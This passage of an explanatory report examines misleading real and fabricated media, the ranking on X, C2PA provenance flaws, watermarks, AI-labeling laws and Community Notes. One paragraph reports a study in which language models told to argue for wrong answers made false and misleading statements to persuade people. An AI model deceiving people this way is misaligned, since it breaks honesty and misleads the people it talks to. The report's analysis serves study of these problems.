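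The most common type of misleading image throughout was one with a false description, usually of an unaltered picture. For example, one post used a photograph of a gas station sign in testing mode as evidence of real prices. Most of these descriptions had been added as text on the picture, so anyone who reshared the picture also spread the falsehood. Images whose text made the false claim were the second most common of the three main types, and altered or generated images were the least common. AI-generated images were very rare until early 2023 and then increased quickly.

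Yi's collection of misleading public statements from 2019 to 2025 has a different pattern. The table shows the main way each of 2,052 messages misled people.

| Main way of misleading | Share | Can every statement in the message be true? |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported inference | 24.8% | Yes |
| Exaggeration or distorted numbers | 22.8% | Usually not |
| Omission or selective presentation | 17.6% | Yes |
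| Fabrication or alteration | 16.1% | No |
| Miscontextualization | 11.2% | No, although the underlying item is real |
| Misattribution | 7.5% | No |

About 42% of the messages could have been entirely true. Adding miscontextualized ones brings the share of real material to about 54%, only a narrow majority. Yi counts more fabrication than miscontextualization, whereas Dufour and colleagues found the reverse. This is probably because 44% of Yi's statements came from politicians and candidates, who are more likely to inflate a number than to post an old photograph with a new date.

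Neither dataset can settle the question, because both largely lack real, ambiguous content, which is what the claim is mostly about. Fact-checkers look for claims they can show to be wrong, so they would rarely check the scuffle clip with the right place and date, or a feed of 20 accurate clips.

Fact-checkers' counts of AI-made content have changed since 2023. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) collects monthly figures from a network of European fact-checkers. According to EDMO (2025), 12% of their articles in October 2025 dealt with content created or manipulated with AI, a record at the time. The share was 16% in December (EDMO, 2026). It reached 20% in January and again in March, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, according to EDMO's *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran* (2026). It fell to about 11% in May, then rose to 15% in June. EDMO's *FIFA World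 Cup 2026* (2026) attributes the June increase partly to a trend for AI-generated videos of soccer fans.

At least 80% of these articles were therefore about something other than AI content, but much of what they covered was also fabricated. Some fabrications, such as invented quotations, don't require AI. In June, for instance, people circulated one in which a Swedish soccer player asked his female fans to stop voting for mass migration.

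### Outrage made to order

Someone who selects real clips has to wait for the right event to happen and be filmed. In the earlier example, filling a feed with 20 clips of misconduct took about 2,000 filmed encounters, whereas with a video generator it takes 20 prompts.

In late 2025, a government shutdown delayed food benefits for 42 million Americans. Videos of furious recipients soon spread on TikTok, Instagram and Facebook, and many of them were AI-generated. *The ‘rage-bait’ era*, an article by Murphy-Robledo in The Independent, describes one of a woman saying she would walk out of a store without paying. It had 600,000 views on Instagram, and another version had 4.4 million. Fox News used the video in an article headlined "SNAP beneficiaries threaten to ransack stores over government shutdown", then changed the headline to say the videos were AI-generated and later took the article down.

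Many commenters believed the video, but they drew different political conclusions from it. One guessed that the woman had voted for Trump, while another told her to get a job and signed off with Trump's slogan. The video's creator told Murphy-Robledo that it was meant to create sympathy for people on benefits, but it seems to have had the opposite effect on many viewers.

Some viewers don't much care whether a video is real. An influencer with 3.5 million subscribers said a video about a mother of seven was probably AI, but criticized the woman's choices anyway. Generated videos like this serve more to illustrate what people already believe than to prove that something happened. EDMO (2026) lists a similar generated video from February, in which "immigrant schoolchildren" harass a teacher in France.

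These cases show that fabricated outrage can reach millions of people and fool professional journalists, but not how much it changes anyone's feelings. Even 5 million views is less than a tenth of what the Chicago Tribune story received, but there were many such videos, and nobody has published a count of their combined views.

### Falsehoods in X's ranking and in chatbots' arguments

People often say that false stories spread faster than true ones, and X's ranking may be part of the reason. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, rebuilt the ranking that Twitter published in 2023 and simulated how posts about the 2024 election would spread. They classified posts by the credibility of the linked websites. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of engagement with low-credibility posts and 46.4% with high-credibility posts.

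Because the ranking adds up its predictions, a post predicted to get few replies can still do well if it is predicted to get enough likes or reposts. Li and Gao found that low-credibility posts therefore got more exposure than they would if posts had to draw replies or quotes. Holding posts back until the ranking predicted enough replies and quotes helped, but changing the weights didn't, and sometimes made the gap worse.

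This doesn't mean that the ranking prefers low-credibility posts to credible ones. Suppose that two posts each draw 100 likes and replies in the proportions that Li and Gao found. With the 2023 weights, the scores are:

- Low credibility: 13.5 × 33.0 + 0.5 × 67.0 = 479
- High credibility: 13.5 × 46.4 + 0.5 × 53.6 = 653

The credible post scores about a third higher. The heavy weight on replies that favored the scuffle clip would therefore also have favored credible sources, which weakly supports the claim that real content causes most of the division. But a credible website can publish a misleading story, and a generated video posted directly to X has no link to classify it by.

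Chatbots more clearly favor false statements when they have to defend a wrong answer. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had language models argue for assigned answers to questions about science, logic and probability, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be at the same size. The models made false statements in 51% of conversations and misleading ones in 37%. Across 3,563 conversations, including some with human persuaders, only 1.4% (51) contained a misleading statement without a false one.

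Models made false statements in 94% of conversations when they had to defend a wrong answer, and in 7% when they had to defend the right one. Questions like these are a hard test of misleading people with selected facts, because few true facts support a wrong answer in physics. Political questions usually have true facts on both sides. Costello and colleagues found that a model told to use only accurate claims could still raise belief in conspiracy theories.

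The odds of persuading someone were also about 1.5 times as high in conversations that contained misleading statements, while false statements had no significant association with success. However, two human raters often disagreed about which statements were misleading, and models defending a wrong answer made false statements so consistently that there was little variation for estimating their effect. The study therefore shows how models behave without restrictions, but it does not show that falsehood works better.

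### What influence campaigns use

Governments that want to divide another country's public have used both authentic and fabricated content. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that posed as Americans online, ran one Facebook page for Texan nationalists and another for American Muslims. It used the pages to call opposing rallies outside the same Islamic center in Houston on the same day. Real people turned up, and footage of them shouting at each other would have passed any authenticity check, even though the organizers were fabricated.

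In 2024, American prosecutors charged two employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, with secretly funneling nearly $10 million to a company in Tennessee. The company published videos by well-known American commentators who, according to the indictment, did not know where the money came from. If the charges are right, the campaign consisted largely of genuine domestic opinion, chosen because it suited Russia, but relied on an invented investor to hide the source of the money.

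More recent campaigns have relied heavily on fabricated content. *Deepfakes on the Front Lines* (2026), by FDD, a Washington think tank that favors a hard line on Iran, attributes most of the AI-generated videos of the 2026 war to networks linked to the Iranian government. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind a Russian operation that used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. According to the news site The Record, some of the operation's claims spread far enough to draw official denials.

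How often a campaign uses fakes is weak evidence of whether they work. Before Hungary's election in April 2026, EDMO found deepfakes of the opposition leader Péter Magyar and an AI-generated image of a huge crowd supporting Prime Minister Viktor Orbán. Most of the false stories favored Orbán's party, but by June Magyar was prime minister. Orbán might have lost by more without them, but one election can't show whether he would have.

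The Russian campaign of 2016 is one of the few that researchers have tested for an effect on polarization. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) matched survey respondents' answers to their Twitter feeds. They found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposure to the Russian accounts, and that exposure had no meaningful relationship with changes in attitudes, polarization or voting. The study did not separate the accounts' authentic content from their fabricated content. It also covered only Twitter, and the most exposed users were already strong Republicans, who had little room to become more partisan.

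### Real events surrounded by fakes

Authentic and fabricated content often appear together. In July 2024 a teenager killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, England. Posts then spread an invented name for the attacker and the false claim that he was an asylum seeker who had arrived by boat, and riots followed in towns across the country. Something similar may have happened in June 2026, when a stabbing in Belfast led to rioting. EDMO recorded an increase in false stories about immigration that month and thought the stabbing was the likely reason.

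During the war in Iran, every kind of content in the definitions circulated at once. AFP's *'Narrative war'* (2026) describes recycled images, video-game footage passed off as missile strikes and AI-generated combat scenes, all circulating within days of the first real strikes. Euronews (2026) reports that some of the game images came from *Arma 3*. It also describes a video of which Iranian media and the Israeli Air Force gave different accounts. The Air Force said it showed an Israeli F-35 shooting down an Iranian jet over Tehran. In Europe, some false stories concerned a drone that hit a British air base in Cyprus on the night of 1–2 March and did little damage. EDMO (2026) identifies the drone's origin as a focus of false claims.

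Fakes also make it easier to dismiss real footage. After rumors spread that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had died, people shared genuine video of him and said it was AI-generated. When users asked X's chatbot Grok about real footage of a destroyed school in Minab, Iran, its answers wrongly placed the school in Pakistan or Afghanistan. Even clear, unaltered footage can become ambiguous, because viewers who dislike what it shows have a plausible reason to doubt it.

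Multiplying each item's effect per view by its number of views doesn't handle such combinations well. Suppose that news of a real stabbing makes people one degree colder toward immigrants, and that a false story about the attacker's background would do the same on its own. If people who see both become four degrees colder, the extra two degrees come from the combination, because each item strengthens the other's effect. An experiment could measure this by showing randomly chosen groups the real report, the false story, both or neither.

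### Where "mainly" holds

Real but misleading stories on Facebook probably did most of the harm to vaccination intentions in early 2021, even under pessimistic assumptions about how many unflagged stories were false. Among images fact-checked up to late 2023, real pictures with false descriptions were the most common kind, although checking the descriptions would have exposed these.

No one has estimated the effect of either kind of content on affective polarization in any period. The experiments on X that made people about two degrees warmer or colder moved hostile posts in their feeds regardless of whether the posts were true. Researchers could adapt the vaccine study's method by showing people real and fabricated political clips, asking for thermometer ratings afterward, and combining the results with each clip's view count.

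The missing view counts matter at least as much as the missing ratings. In 2021, flagged falsehoods would have needed about 400 million views, or 15% of all views of vaccine links, to do as much harm as the unflagged stories, but they received only 0.3%. Generated video may have narrowed the gap since then, but only the platforms have the data to measure the change.

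## What provenance, watermarks and context notes can do

Tools that check where a file came from can expose many fakes, as well as some real clips with false dates or missing parts. But a real, complete clip should pass these checks, even if a ranking system shows it to the people it will anger most. New laws in the European Union and California mostly concern marking AI-made content, although the EU also regulates ranking. Notes that add missing context address the problem more directly, but they often appear late and can't settle what an ambiguous clip shows.

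### How a signed record works

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. It publishes a standard for provenance records, the signed data that state where a file came from and how people edited it. The process has five steps:

1. A camera, phone or AI generator creates a file and computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the part of the file it covers.
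2. The device or program lists statements about the file, such as the time and whether AI was involved, and stores the hash with them.
3. It signs the list with a secret key. A certificate from an approved authority links that key to a company or product.
4. If someone edits the file in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a signed entry describing the edit.
5. A checking program, called a validator, recomputes the hash, checks the signature and certificate, and displays the statements.

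A valid provenance record shows who signed a file, what they stated about it and whether the protected part has changed since. It doesn't show that the statements are true. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), says that trust in the content should depend on trust in the signer. Microsoft helped found C2PA, so it has no obvious reason to understate what the records can do.

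Records are also easy to lose. A screenshot doesn't include the record, and some social media sites strip it from uploaded files. Converting a file to another format invalidates the hash even when the picture looks the same, according to *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026). A missing record is therefore weak evidence that something is fake.

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) identifies security flaws in the standard itself. For example, the standard doesn't require validators to check whether a certificate has been revoked. After someone showed that a Nikon camera could be made to sign an AI-generated image, Nikon revoked the camera's certificate. Months later, one validator still reported the signature as valid, while another reported it as invalid.

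Other flaws concern time and place, the details people falsify when they present a clip out of context. An attacker can replace a signed file's timestamp without breaking the signature. Google's Pixel 10 Pro stores the location outside the protected part of the file. The researchers changed the location in one photograph, and a validator displayed the false location. Records can also expire. An image from an Arizona government pilot program passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file.

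Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence until its designers fix these problems. The designers adopted some of the team's suggestions in the January 2026 version, but addressed none of the remaining concerns in the April version.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

An invisible watermark is a signal in the picture or sound itself, so it can survive changes that destroy an attached record. In a simplified scheme, a program uses a secret key to split a picture's million pixels into two random halves. The program then brightens one half by one step on a 255-step scale and darkens the other by one step, which nobody would notice.

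A decoder with the key compares the average brightness of the two halves. The averages typically differ by about 0.1 in an ordinary picture, where brightness varies by about 50 steps from pixel to pixel, but by about 2 in the marked picture. If someone crops the picture to a quarter of its size, the typical chance difference rises to only 0.2, so the mark is still easy to detect if the decoder can determine which part remains.

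A watermark suggests that a particular company's system made or changed the content, though attackers can forge one if they learn how it works. Content without a watermark may still be made or changed by AI, because many freely available generators don't add watermarks and skilled attackers can remove them.

A fingerprint is a code computed from a file without changing it. To make one, a program might shrink a picture to a grid of 64 squares and write 1 for each square brighter than the picture's average and 0 for each darker one. Unlike a C2PA hash, this code stays nearly the same when someone compresses or resizes the picture. The program then searches a database for similar codes to find out whether anyone has recorded the picture before. Different pictures sometimes have similar codes, so Young and colleagues recommend that a person check the matches.

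The three tools can support each other. If a file loses its provenance record, an identification number in its watermark can lead to a stored copy. Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results that the three tools could give for a file created and signed in a secure online service. Twenty gave high confidence about the file's origin, and all twenty relied on an exact match with a signed record. These counts don't show how likely each combination is. For now, most real files would fall into the lowest confidence category because they have never had a record.

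### Four clips and three tools

Suppose that people post four clips:

- an AI-generated video of a mayor pocketing an envelope of cash
- a real video of a flooded street in 2012, posted as this morning's
- a video of the town hall scuffle that originally combined several cameras, cut to the one angle that favors the protester
- a complete, correctly described video of the scuffle, which a ranking system shows to the people it will anger most

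The table shows what each tool could reveal.

| Clip | Signed record | Watermark | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | That a generator made it, if the record survives | That a generator made it, if the generator added a mark and nobody removed it | An earlier copy, if someone has already logged the fake |
| Real, false date | The original date, if the camera signed it and nobody altered the timestamp | Nothing | An older copy that disproves the new date |
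| Real, cut to one angle | The cut, if the editing program recorded it and the record survives | Nothing | Possibly the longer original |
| Real, complete, promoted to an angry audience | No fault | No fault | No fault |

Fingerprints may be the most useful tool for the flood video. If they match it to a copy from 2012, the video can't show this morning's flood, even if it has no digital signature from the camera. But failing to find an older copy wouldn't prove that the video was new.

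The one-angle video is harder to catch than the table suggests. If an editor cuts it from a longer recording, a provenance record could show the cut. But someone with separate files from five cameras can post the one that suits them, and its record would show no edits because nobody has edited it. Each bystander's video of the Minneapolis shooting could likewise pass as an unedited recording from one position.

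Better technology wouldn't change the result for the last clip. Someone could put one copy of the complete scuffle clip in the town archive while a ranking system puts an identical copy, with the same caption, at the top of a million feeds. Even a check that never made a mistake about whether a file is authentic or its caption correct would have to give both copies the same result, because it doesn't examine the audience or the ranking. It would correctly identify both as authentic.

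The same argument applies to a feed of 20 police misconduct clips chosen from 10,000 encounters. Each clip passes when checked individually, but together they make misconduct look more common than it is. To detect that, a tool would need information about the clips the feed left out.

### Where authenticity checks help

Authenticity checks can still reduce the harm from real events when fakes spread alongside them. In the earlier example, a real stabbing and a false story about the attacker together made people four degrees colder toward immigrants. Removing the false story would prevent three of those degrees, even though the story would have caused only one on its own. These numbers are hypothetical, but fakes did spread alongside real events in Southport and during the war in Iran.

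The tools can also help people defend real footage against claims that it is fake. Young and colleagues consider a digital signature on the original file the only protection they can trust for this. Software that looks for signs of AI generation can't give the same assurance. They guess that Microsoft's detectors might be right about 95% of the time when the output comes from a known generator and nobody has altered it to fool them, and off-the-shelf detectors do much worse.

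False claims that a real video is fake may work less well than people fear. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno reported experiments in which more than 15,000 Americans learned about real political scandals and then read the politician's response. Calling the story misinformation won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but generally not when they had watched a video of it. The researchers collected their data before convincing AI video became common, so the result may no longer hold.

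Provenance records can also help people discredit real footage. Young and colleagues describe an attack in which someone puts a real photograph into an AI tool and makes a trivial edit. The new record correctly states that AI changed the picture, and a careless website then labels the whole picture as AI-generated. Showing where the edit occurred would make the trick easier to spot.

As signed files become common, viewers may start to distrust unsigned ones, including evidence of abuses filmed by people who can't safely use a signing service or who lack a suitable device, such as a bystander with an old phone.

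### Whether a label makes a misleading clip more believable

People may assume that a clip labeled authentic also gives a fair account. Existing experiments come close to testing this, but none separately tests a real but misleading clip with a badge confirming that a camera recorded it.

For *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), K. J. Kevin Feng and colleagues showed 595 people in the United States and Britain social media posts with and without provenance information. The information often made people more doubtful of deceptive posts, especially when it showed that someone had combined several images. But when it was incomplete or invalid, people sometimes disbelieved honest posts too, which suggests that they took problems with the provenance information as a sign that the content was false.

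AI labels have a similar effect. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (2024), Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that the label lowered the perceived accuracy of both true and false headlines, by about a third as much as labeling a headline false did. Hedrih's article described a label that did not make policy messages less persuasive, so people may rate a labeled item as less accurate but be just as persuaded by its argument.

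There is also evidence that a missing label can raise credibility. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues put warnings on some false headlines but not others. People who saw this mix rated the unmarked false headlines as slightly more accurate than a comparison group that saw no warnings. If platforms label most AI-generated clips, a real but misleading clip could gain credibility in the same way. To test this directly, researchers could show people on both sides the scuffle clip with a camera badge, with no badge, or in a feed where other clips carry AI labels, then ask them what happened and how confident they are.

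### What the labeling laws require

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires companies that provide generative AI systems to put machine-readable marks on their output and to make detection possible. People and organizations that use AI professionally must visibly label deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has checked its substance and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the marking duty applies from 2 December 2026 to systems that were already on the market before August. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

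A voluntary code of practice sets out practical ways to comply. The final version came out in June, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the code adequate, so companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply.

Ranking real content falls outside these duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exclude recommender systems that "only select or rank existing content" from the marking duty. Platforms that only distribute other people's AI-generated content don't have to label it as deepfakes, but the Commission encourages them to preserve existing marks. The guidelines are not binding, but these exclusions follow from the law's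 focus on how content is made.

The guidelines also exempt standard editing such as minor cropping. An AI edit that changes a video's meaning may need a mark, but the rule doesn't cover cutting out an inconvenient angle by hand.

Chatbots are less exempt, because AI-generated summaries need marks. A mark on the health-plan summary described earlier would show that AI wrote it, but not that the model had a goal or chose its wording to serve that goal.

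California's law also focuses on how content is made. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) describes the problem as online content that "appears genuine, but is actually false". The law took effect on 2 August and requires large AI providers to embed hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, offer users a visible label and provide a free detection tool, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026).

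The state changed those rules less than two months later. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the amendment, SB 1000, took effect on 30 September. It dropped the requirement to offer a visible label but kept the hidden disclosure, extended the law to providers with fewer than a million users, and exempted minor changes such as cropping and resizing.

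From 1 January 2027, a 2025 amendment requires large platforms to detect provenance data in the content they distribute. They must also tell users when reliable data are available and let users inspect them, according to a California Legislature analysis of SB 1000. The data could help someone discover that the flood video is from 2012. They would also confirm that the complete scuffle clip came from a real camera.

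### Laws that reach the ranking

The EU's Digital Services Act deals with ranking more directly. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their services create, including harm to elections and civic discourse, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The assessment must cover the design of recommender systems. The duty applies to the effects of the service as well as to illegal content, so a platform can't dismiss a risk just because the posts involved are real.

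The law doesn't define an unacceptable level of division or require companies to measure affective polarization. Companies write their own assessments, which outside auditors and the Commission then examine. In January 2026 the Commission extended an investigation of X to cover the risks from its recommender system, including its switch to a ranking based on Grok. An audit of what the ranking promotes wouldn't be enough to show that it divides people.

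Platforms of this size must also offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, meaning it doesn't base recommendations on personal data about the user's behavior or interests. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to let Dutch Facebook and Instagram users keep this choice, after the digital rights group Bits of Freedom complained that the apps switched people back to the profiled feed. Meta said it would appeal.

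A feed without profiling can keep a platform from finding the users a clip will anger. But such a feed doesn't have to be chronological. A platform could show everyone the day's most-replied-to posts, which might put the scuffle clip at the top of every feed. Even a chronological option may do little to reduce dislike, judging by the feed-switching experiments.

In the United States, free-speech law limits what governments can require. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges posts according to its own content standards. The Court left open whether this also applies to feeds that respond only to users' behavior, as much engagement-based ranking does. Another approach is to regulate addictive design. Law360's *Calif. Enacts Laws To Curb Addictive Feeds, AI Risks For Kids* reports that California has barred social media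 companies from offering teenagers personalized accounts with addictive features. This restricts ranking, but its purpose is to protect children from compulsive use.

### How Community Notes chooses a note

Adding a missing fact can sometimes correct a misleading item that would pass every authenticity check. For example, a note about the deaths in the comparison group would be enough to correct the heart-drug headline. Community Notes, which began in 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch, lets X users write such notes. Other users rate them, and X displays a note under the post if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

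X published the method, which doesn't ask raters about their politics. It looks for patterns in past ratings and places each rater on a scale according to which notes they tend to like. In the basic version, the software predicts each rating with this formula:

predicted rating = μ + u + n + (f × g)

μ is the average rating across all notes, and u is how generous the rater is. The rater's position on the scale is f and the note's is g, so their product is high when the two are on the same side. n is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint. The software adjusts all these numbers until the predictions closely fit the actual ratings. It also penalizes large values, more heavily for n than for the positions, so it attributes support to viewpoint where it can. Under the original rules, a note generally needed an n of at least 0.40 to appear.

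Suppose 100 people rate each of two notes, with 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful. The average rating across all notes is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and they fall into two camps at −1 and +1.

| | First camp | Second camp | Overall | Approximate n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note praising one side | 95 of 95 find it helpful | 0 of 5 | 95% | 0 |
| Note adding a missing fact | 48 of 50 | 47 of 50 | 95% | 0.45 |

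For the one-sided note, the camps' averages are 1 and 0. Their midpoint is 0.5, the same as the average for all notes, so n is zero. The factual note's midpoint is 0.95, which is 0.45 above the average. The software would display only the factual note, although a simple vote would score both the same. This calculation leaves out the penalties, which would lower the 0.45 somewhat, and the rules X has added over the years.

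The Community Notes method resembles the ranking that used the lower of two parties' scores, and that ranking had little measurable effect on polarization. But Community Notes applies the method to the correction and leaves the original post where it is.

### Half the reposts, too late

Context notes reduce sharing once they appear. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025), Isaac Slaughter and colleagues studied about 40,000 posts on X for which users had proposed notes. They compared posts that received a visible note with a weighted mix of similar posts that did not. After a note appeared, reposts fell by about 46%, likes by 44%, replies by 22% and views by 14%.

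Over a post's lifetime, however, notes reduced reposts by only about 12%. This implies that roughly three-quarters of the reposts had already happened when the note appeared, since cutting the remaining quarter by 46% would reduce the total by about 12%. Replies fell by only half as much as reposts, so much of the argument under a post may continue after a note appears.

The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (2025) examined about 1.76 million Community Notes from 2021 to early 2025 and found that more than 90% never reached the public. Some were presumably wrong or unnecessary, but the need for agreement also keeps out accurate notes that one side dislikes. Yuwei Chuai and colleagues (2024), in *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, found no overall reduction in engagement with misleading posts after X introduced the feature, and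 suggested that the notes came too late.

AI could help context notes appear sooner. In 2025 X began letting AI programs write notes, with human raters deciding which ones to display. Faster writing helps only if the delay comes from waiting for someone to write the note, because people on both sides still have to see and rate it.

Readers seem to value the explanation. In *Community notes increase trust in social media fact-checking* (2024), Chiara Drolsbach, Kirill Solovev and Nicolas Pröllochs showed 1,810 Americans misleading and accurate posts. People across the political spectrum trusted notes that explained the missing context more than simple warnings that a post was misleading. These studies measured trust and sharing, not whether notes make people dislike their opponents less.

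Note writers can add less to ambiguous clips. They could explain that the scuffle video starts after the first contact, which people on both sides might find helpful, but they can't say who started the fight if no recording shows it. A note on one post also doesn't correct a lopsided selection of posts. It would help viewers of the feed of 20 misconduct clips to know that misconduct occurred in 100 of the 10,000 encounters. But such figures rarely exist, and a note under any single clip might look like an attempt to excuse the misconduct.

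### Objections to demoting divisive content

A platform could instead show divisive posts to fewer people, even when the posts are true. The experiment on X that moved hostile posts down people's feeds suggests that this can make users slightly warmer toward the other party. But someone has to decide which posts count as divisive, and that decision can be biased. Maarten Sap and colleagues (*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, 2019) found that language classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans as offensive as other tweets. Newer models may do better, but any definition of hostility depends partly on which group's manners are treated as normal.

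Errors also add up when most posts are harmless. Suppose that 110 of every 1,000 posts are hostile, about the share in the X experiment. A classifier that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest would demote 99 hostile posts and 89 harmless ones, so nearly half of its demotions would be mistakes.

Even a perfect classifier would demote some important material. In a 1966 Gallup poll, 63% of Americans had an unfavorable opinion of Martin Luther King Jr. A ranking that required approval from both supporters and opponents of civil rights would have given opponents a veto and hidden much of the movement's news. Video of police violence matters, and can be divisive, because it shows things some viewers don't want to believe.

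Platforms have already tried showing less political content overall. In February 2024, Meta stopped recommending political content from unfamiliar accounts on Instagram and Threads unless users asked for it. Journalists and activists objected that the company had cut their reach without clearly defining "political". Meta reversed the policy in January 2025. With such a rule, a platform doesn't have to judge individual posts, but it treats an insult much like a report on a new law.

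Letting users decide has a different drawback. Milli and colleagues found that ranking tweets by what people say they want mainly spares them attacks on their own side. Ranking by users' stated values might also reduce their contact with people whose values differ. How much they would lose is unclear, because the opposing posts that engagement-based ranking favors are often hostile and may not reflect what most opponents think.

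These objections apply to some extent to any ranking, since moving one post up pushes another down. Engagement-based ranking already demotes legitimate news. X's ranked feed, for example, had a smaller share of posts from news outlets. Keeping the existing system is therefore also a choice about what people see.

Some ranking changes don't require judging content. X lowered the weight of a reply, which roughly halved the scuffle clip's lead over the festival clip in the earlier calculation. Nobody had to decide whether the scuffle was divisive or whose account of it was right. But the same change would demote a post that drew hundreds of friendly replies, such as a request for advice about a sick dog.
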